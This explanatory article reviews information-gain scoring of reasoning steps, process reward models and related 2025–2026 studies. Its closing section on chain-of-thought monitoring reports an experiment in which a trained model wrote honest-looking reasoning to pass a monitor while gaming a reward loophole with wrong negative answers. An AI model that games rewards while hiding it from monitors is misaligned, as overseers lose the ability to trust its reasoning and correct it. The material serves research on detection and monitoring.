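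The high gain for subtraction is hard to reconcile with the theory. Every subtraction is in a solution with a wrong multiplication. Theorem 3.3 implies that a subtraction after the wrong multiplication should have zero gain, yet subtraction has the highest average gain of the four. Ton and colleagues do not report how often the subtraction comes after the error, but it does in all three solutions they print.

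One of those solutions suggests how the gain can stay positive after an error. The problem describes a room with 40 two-person chairs, two-fifths of them empty and the rest full. The solution starts with the total capacity, "40 chairs * 2 people per chair = 134 people", and never uses the result. It then correctly finds 16 empty chairs and subtracts to get 24 occupied ones, but finishes with a second wrong multiplication, 24 × 2 = 63. Although the subtraction comes after an error, 24 is correct and only needs doubling to give the right answer, 48, so reading that step should make a supervisor more confident. A positive gain is therefore sensible here. The theorem describes one path leaving another for good, which does not fit this solution.

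The test of individual steps covered only multiplication and subtraction. Information gain flagged 95% of the wrong multiplications, but also 62% of the correct subtractions, for an accuracy of 0.72. The ORM flagged every step of both kinds and had an accuracy of 0.58. Most individual subtractions fell below the threshold even though their average gain was 1.06, which can happen when a minority of steps have very large gains. A developer could use information gain to learn that the model has trouble with multiplication, but would get little help in deciding which step of a particular solution to distrust.

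### Competition problems with human labels

The human labels in PRM800K allowed a test that did not depend on planted errors. Ton and colleagues trained another GPT-2 supervisor without these labels and used them only to check the results.

In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to count how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The solution correctly states that such a number must be a multiple of 60 and that the next multiple, 120, is too big. The answer is therefore 1, but the solution then lists both 60 and 90. To score these steps well, the supervisor has to connect the remark about 120 with a count of one, which is a different skill from copying or adding numbers already on the page.

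The average gain was 0.168 for steps that people had marked correct, 0.058 for incorrect steps and −0.011 for neutral ones. If the logarithms are again natural, a correct step raised the typical probability of an answer token by about 18% and an incorrect step by about 6%, while a neutral step lowered it by about 1%. Correct steps helped the supervisor most, but incorrect steps also helped on average, unlike neutral ones. This fits the idea that a step can contain a mistake and still advance the solution, for instance by choosing the right method but making an error in the calculation. It also means that a low gain isn't enough to tell an error from a harmless remark.

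In an appendix, Ton and colleagues write that steps labelled uninformative or incorrect "consistently show low or negative information gain". Averages cannot establish consistency, and the classification results suggest that the scores of correct and wrong steps overlap a good deal. Information gain had an accuracy of 0.74, against 0.69 for the ORM, but its false positive rate was 0.37, about twice the ORM's 0.18. Since it was more accurate overall despite the extra false alarms, it must have caught a larger share of the wrong steps. Which detector is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone searching for errors to study might accept the false alarms, but someone using the scores to penalise a model's wrong steps during training would also penalise more than a third of the correct ones.

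This result also reverses the main criticism of the existing methods, that they flag too many correct steps. The ORM flagged too many in the simulation and on the filtered word problems, where Ton and colleagues had set things up so that something other than the faulty step could predict failure. Its false positive rates were 0.07 and 0.18 in the two experiments with natural errors. Math-Shepherd did raise many false alarms on natural errors in the arithmetic experiment.

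None of the four experiments compares information gain with a trained PRM. The appendix compares only their properties, listing information gain as scalable and PRMs as unscalable because only PRMs need labelled steps. It also says that information gain "generalizes across datasets without requiring per-task supervision", though Ton and colleagues trained a new supervisor for every experiment, and five for the simulation. Running a PRM on the same PRM800K test solutions would have shown how much accuracy a developer loses without step labels.

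## Later tests and the reliability of model reasoning

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give mixed support for scoring a step by its effect on the predicted answer. In the closest test, a step's support for the correct answer was a poor guide by itself and became useful only after the researchers subtracted its support for wrong answers. Several other studies cite Ton and colleagues but measure the model's uncertainty, which can fall even as the model moves toward a wrong answer. None of these studies trained a supervisor model as Ton and colleagues did.

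### Subtracting support for wrong answers

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, score a step by how far it moves a model towards the correct answer and away from wrong ones. They do not cite Ton and colleagues, but the first half of their score closely resembles sample-wise information gain. For a question q, a step s, the correct answer A and M wrong answers Ãₘ, the score is

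r(s) = [log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − (1/M) Σ [log p(Ãₘ | q, s) − log p(Ãₘ | q)]

They call this contrastive pointwise mutual information, "pointwise" because it concerns a single case and not an average. In the doubling problem whose answer is 50, a step might raise the probability of 50 from 0.1 to 0.2 but raise the probability of 60 from 0.1 to 0.4. The gain towards the correct answer is +1 bit, so a detector with a threshold of zero would not flag the step. If 60 is the only wrong answer in the comparison, the contrastive score is 1 − 2 = −1 bit.

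The probabilities come from an existing model, Qwen3-8B-Base, so there is no supervisor to train. The same model supplies four wrong answers per problem. When it keeps getting an easy problem right, Lee and colleagues make wrong answers using hand-written rules, such as flipping a sign. They also average the score over four wordings of the prompt. As written, their formula compares the question plus one step with the question alone, whereas information gain compares successive stages of a solution. A line that repeats an earlier result should therefore have almost no information gain, but it can still get a good contrastive score.

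Lee and colleagues used the scores to label the steps of 80,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd data and trained a PRM on those labels. They then trained a second PRM on labels from eight sampled completions, the Math-Shepherd approach. They compared the two on ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. Human annotators have marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there is none.

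One measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on contrastive labels had almost the same AUC as the one trained on labels from completions (0.765 against 0.759), but its labels took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens to produce.

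The usual ProcessBench measure, F1, is stricter. It is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which a detector finds the exact first error and the share of flawless solutions that it passes, so it is low if either share is low. Averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, F1 was 34.6 with contrastive labels and 27.7 with labels from completions. A more compute-intensive method, which also samples completions from a second model to measure progress, reached 36.6. Lee and colleagues found that contrastive scores were noisy at the start of a solution, and reached 36.8 by using completions for the first step and contrastive scores afterwards. This hybrid still took 70% less time than completions alone. All these scores are low for finding exactly where a solution failed.

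### The correct answer on its own

Lee and colleagues also trained PRMs on each half of the formula separately. The last column of the table shows how often the PRM's choice from eight solutions was correct on MATH problems.

| Part of the score used for labels | AUC | Correct choices on MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the correct answer | 0.419 | 41.6 |
| Support for wrong answers, subtracted | 0.725 | 40.8 |
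| Both | 0.765 | 50.4 |

The correct-answer half, the part closest to information gain, did worse than guessing at telling correct steps from wrong ones. It did barely better than a control with an AUC of 0.379, in which Lee and colleagues replaced every label after the first step with a random number. They attribute the failure to reward hacking, meaning that a model can raise the probability of the right answer without learning to reject misleading steps.

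There may be a simpler explanation. An untrained model that has read only a question might continue with anything, so a line like "now we just add these" makes it more likely to state a number. This raises the probability of right and wrong answers alike, and the subtraction cancels this increase. Ton and colleagues train their supervisor to produce an answer after every truncated solution, which should remove much of this effect. The result therefore does not show that information gain fails with a trained supervisor. It does suggest an easy improvement, which is to subtract the probabilities that the trained supervisor assigns to wrong answers.

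The theoretical argument in the same paper is less convincing than the experiment. Lee and colleagues derive their score as an approximation to the Jeffreys divergence, which measures how much a step changes the model's answer probabilities. This divergence is never negative, and it grows whether the change is for better or worse. But the actual scores run from about −3 to 3, and a detector needs the negative ones. The derivation also assumes that the model almost always gives the correct answer after reading the step, which is least likely when the step is wrong.

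Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) also used gain towards the answer as part of a training reward in *Pinpointing Crucial Steps*. The model being trained estimated how much each step contributed to the answer, and steps that contributed more received larger rewards. Their model scored 34.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 23.3% with a standard training method. But they also changed the order and difficulty of the training problems and how the model explored alternatives, so the comparison doesn't show how much the step scores helped.

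### Uncertainty about the next word

Measuring a model's uncertainty is cheaper still, because it does not require the correct answer. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, cite Ton and colleagues as one inspiration and test whether a drop in uncertainty distinguishes correct steps from wrong ones. At each token, they take the entropy of the model's prediction for what comes next. The average over a step is Hₜ, and the step's uncertainty reduction is

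ΔHₜ = Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ

This measures the model's confidence in the text, which is different from its confidence in the answer. A model may write "2 × 25 = 60" with high confidence, or have low confidence in how to begin a new and useful approach.

Wei and colleagues tested five models, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, on ProcessBench. They compared correct steps with first wrong steps and left out everything after the first error. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, so the drop in uncertainty was no better than guessing at telling the two apart. The average drop for correct steps differed from that for wrong steps by at most 0.12 standard deviations, below the 0.2 conventionally considered a small effect.

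Whole solutions were easier to tell apart because correct ones generally finished with lower entropy than incorrect ones, although the decline was weaker for the two Qwen3 models on some of the harder problems. Wei and colleagues based a training reward for concise reasoning on this pattern, but they give it only when the final answer is correct. Their experiment is good evidence against using a single drop in token entropy to find errors. It doesn't test information gain, because ΔHₜ is calculated without the correct answer.

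### Growing more certain of a wrong answer

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that a model's uncertainty about the final answer, like its uncertainty about the next token, can fall while the model gets further from the truth on average.

In their counterexample, a question has two possible answers, and the model initially gives each a probability of 0.5. It then writes one of two steps, each half the time. After one step it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and after the other 0.1. The model becomes more certain in both cases, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47. But the expected gain towards the correct answer, in bits, is

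½ log₂(0.9/0.5) + ½ log₂(0.1/0.5) = ½ log₂ 0.36 ≈ −0.74

The bad step loses more than the good one gains.

This does not contradict Proposition 3.4, under which average information gain cannot be negative, because that result requires accurate probabilities. The model in the counterexample has 90% confidence after every step but is right only half the time. Over many such problems, a supervisor trained on the correct answers would learn that the steps predict the answer no better than chance. It would keep the probability at 0.5 after every step, so the measured gain would be zero. The counterexample is therefore a good reason to train the supervisor on correct answers rather than replace it with the model's own confidence.

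Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also criticise Ton and colleagues directly, for assuming that reasoning steps reduce uncertainty about the truth without showing why training would produce such steps. This is a fair objection to the intuition behind the method, that each correct step should add information. It is a weaker objection to the score itself, which compares each step with the known answer and can be zero or negative.

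They propose stating the missing condition explicitly, as the stepwise informativeness assumption. It requires that steps that make the model more certain also move it towards the correct answer on average. They did not test this step by step because of the computation required. Instead, they measured in sixteen models the correlation, along each solution, between the model's uncertainty about its answer and the negative log-probability of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tends to become more likely as uncertainty falls.

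Training made a large difference. On GSM8K, the correlation was −0.32 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for the version tuned to follow instructions. When Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on worked GSM8K solutions, its correlation rose from negative to positive. But some base models already had high correlations, including Qwen2.5-14B at 0.78.

On the harder MATH problems, many correlations were negative. The most extreme case was a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose correlation fell from 0.80 on GSM8K to −0.77. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute such failures to problems that exceed a model's abilities. Their limit of 600 tokens per solution may also have contributed, since a model trained to reason at length could easily reach the limit before finishing. If their explanation is right, a model's certainty is least trustworthy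 on problems it cannot solve, where users most need a warning.

### An application to medical questions

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* (2025) applies gain towards the correct answer outside mathematics, without citing Ton and colleagues. GPT-4o first divides a model's answer to a medical question into steps. A Qwen2.5-7B model with no further training is given the steps one at a time, and a step's gain is how much it lowers the perplexity of the correct answer. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so 1 means certainty and higher values mean the model gives the answer a lower probability.

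The researchers added a separate measure, the Knowledge Index, because a gain does not show that a step is true. For each step, GPT-4o identifies the medical claim, looks it up in textbooks and judges whether the two agree. The index is the share of steps that pass. In one of their examples, a patient has lost hearing after chemotherapy, and the question is how the responsible drug works. A model wrongly chose carboplatin over cisplatin, then gave the wrong mechanism. Both drugs work by cross-linking DNA, so if the model had named carboplatin but described its mechanism correctly, the step would have contained an error and still pointed to the right answer.

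Averaged over five medical benchmarks, the Knowledge Index had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy, about 0.3 higher than the gain's. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, the correlations were 0.897 for the Knowledge Index and 0.465 for the gain. These figures come from a few trained variants of two seven-billion-parameter models, so they are weak evidence about medical reasoning in general.

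The choice of perplexity also affects the results. A drop in perplexity from 100 to 50 and a drop from 2 to 1 both double the typical token probability, and both would add one bit per token to information gain, but the first counts fifty times as much when gains are measured in perplexity. Average gains were around 9 on the MedMCQA benchmark and around 0.2 on PubMedQA, so an average across benchmarks mostly reflects MedMCQA.

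The score for a whole solution also depends on its length, because it is the average gain per step, or the total drop in perplexity divided by the number of steps. A solution with twice as many steps and the same total drop would score half as much, even if every step were sound. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised accuracy but cut this average by more than a third, and the researchers conclude that this fine-tuning harms reasoning. They also found that the fine-tuned models wrote more redundant steps.

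### Correct, useful and faithful steps

A step can be correct, useful for predicting the answer, or faithful, and it can have any of these properties without the others. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Information gain measures usefulness, which is how much the step helps a particular reader predict the correct answer. Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer.

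A step can be correct but useless, like a repeated sum, or wrong but useful, like the earlier slip of writing 153770 instead of 153870. Faithfulness is harder to see from the text. Two models might both write "12 + 13 = 25, 2 × 25 = 50", with one using the 25 to find the 50 and the other recalling the answer from training and writing the working without using it. The supervisor gives both texts the same scores because they are identical, so no threshold could separate the two models. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by changing the 25 to 35 and seeing whether the model's final answer changes.

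Information gain tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it works only on problems with known answers. Developers can use it on a test set to find a model's weak skills, but it cannot be used to check the reply to a user's new question.

Lee and colleagues avoid this limit by using known answers only to label the training data, so their trained PRM can score steps on new problems. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use no known answers even in training. They place a mark for "correct" or "incorrect" after each step and use an existing language model to estimate how probable each arrangement of marks is, evaluating many solutions together. They then train a PRM to find the most plausible position for the first error. On ProcessBench, this PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model used to evaluate solutions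 one at a time.

That method targets correctness directly, so it is better suited to finding mistakes. Human labels are still useful, though. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that, in a comparison on ProcessBench, a PRM with large-scale step supervision had the best overall result, and one trained on substitute labels did very badly.

### Information for a monitor

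Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, such as cheating to make code pass its tests. This works only if the reasoning reveals something about what the model does, whether or not its answer is correct. Anwar and colleagues, who cite Ton and colleagues, use mutual information to work out when such monitoring is possible.

Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the model's output and B the behaviour of interest, which depends on the output and possibly the prompt. Anwar and colleagues compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. The improvement in accuracy, δ, satisfies

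0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(B; Z | X))

so the reasoning can help only if it contains information about the behaviour that the prompt lacks. They then split the information that the reasoning carries about the output into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(B; Z | X) + I(O; Z | B, X)

The first part concerns the behaviour and the second concerns everything else about the output. Neither can be negative, so if the total is zero, the first part is also zero and the reasoning cannot help the monitor. Some mutual information between reasoning and output is therefore necessary, but it is not sufficient, because all of it may lie in the second part. For example, a model might write notes about which variable names and libraries to use, which would help a reader predict much of the code but give no clue that it will contain memorised test answers.

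Positive mutual information also does not show that the model used its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues point out that an explanation made up after the fact, or one that quotes the output, also meets the condition. Real monitors may also misread what the reasoning implies about the output, or fail to recognise the behaviour even when they know the output. All of this assumes that the model writes out its reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without doing so.

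An experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows how much a model's answer can differ from its reasoning. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems and deliberately gave any negative number the same reward as the correct answer. The model also earned reward when a monitor found no signs of cheating in its reasoning. It learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then exploit the loophole by answering with a negative number.

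Anwar and colleagues reduced this behaviour by adding a reward for mutual information between reasoning and output. The reward compares the output's probability given its own reasoning with its average probability across sixteen pieces of reasoning for the same problem. Honest-looking work towards 50 does little to make an output of −1 more likely, so the reward is small. If the reasoning did lead towards 50, each step could still score highly on information gain, because that score depends on the correct answer and not on the model's output of −1.
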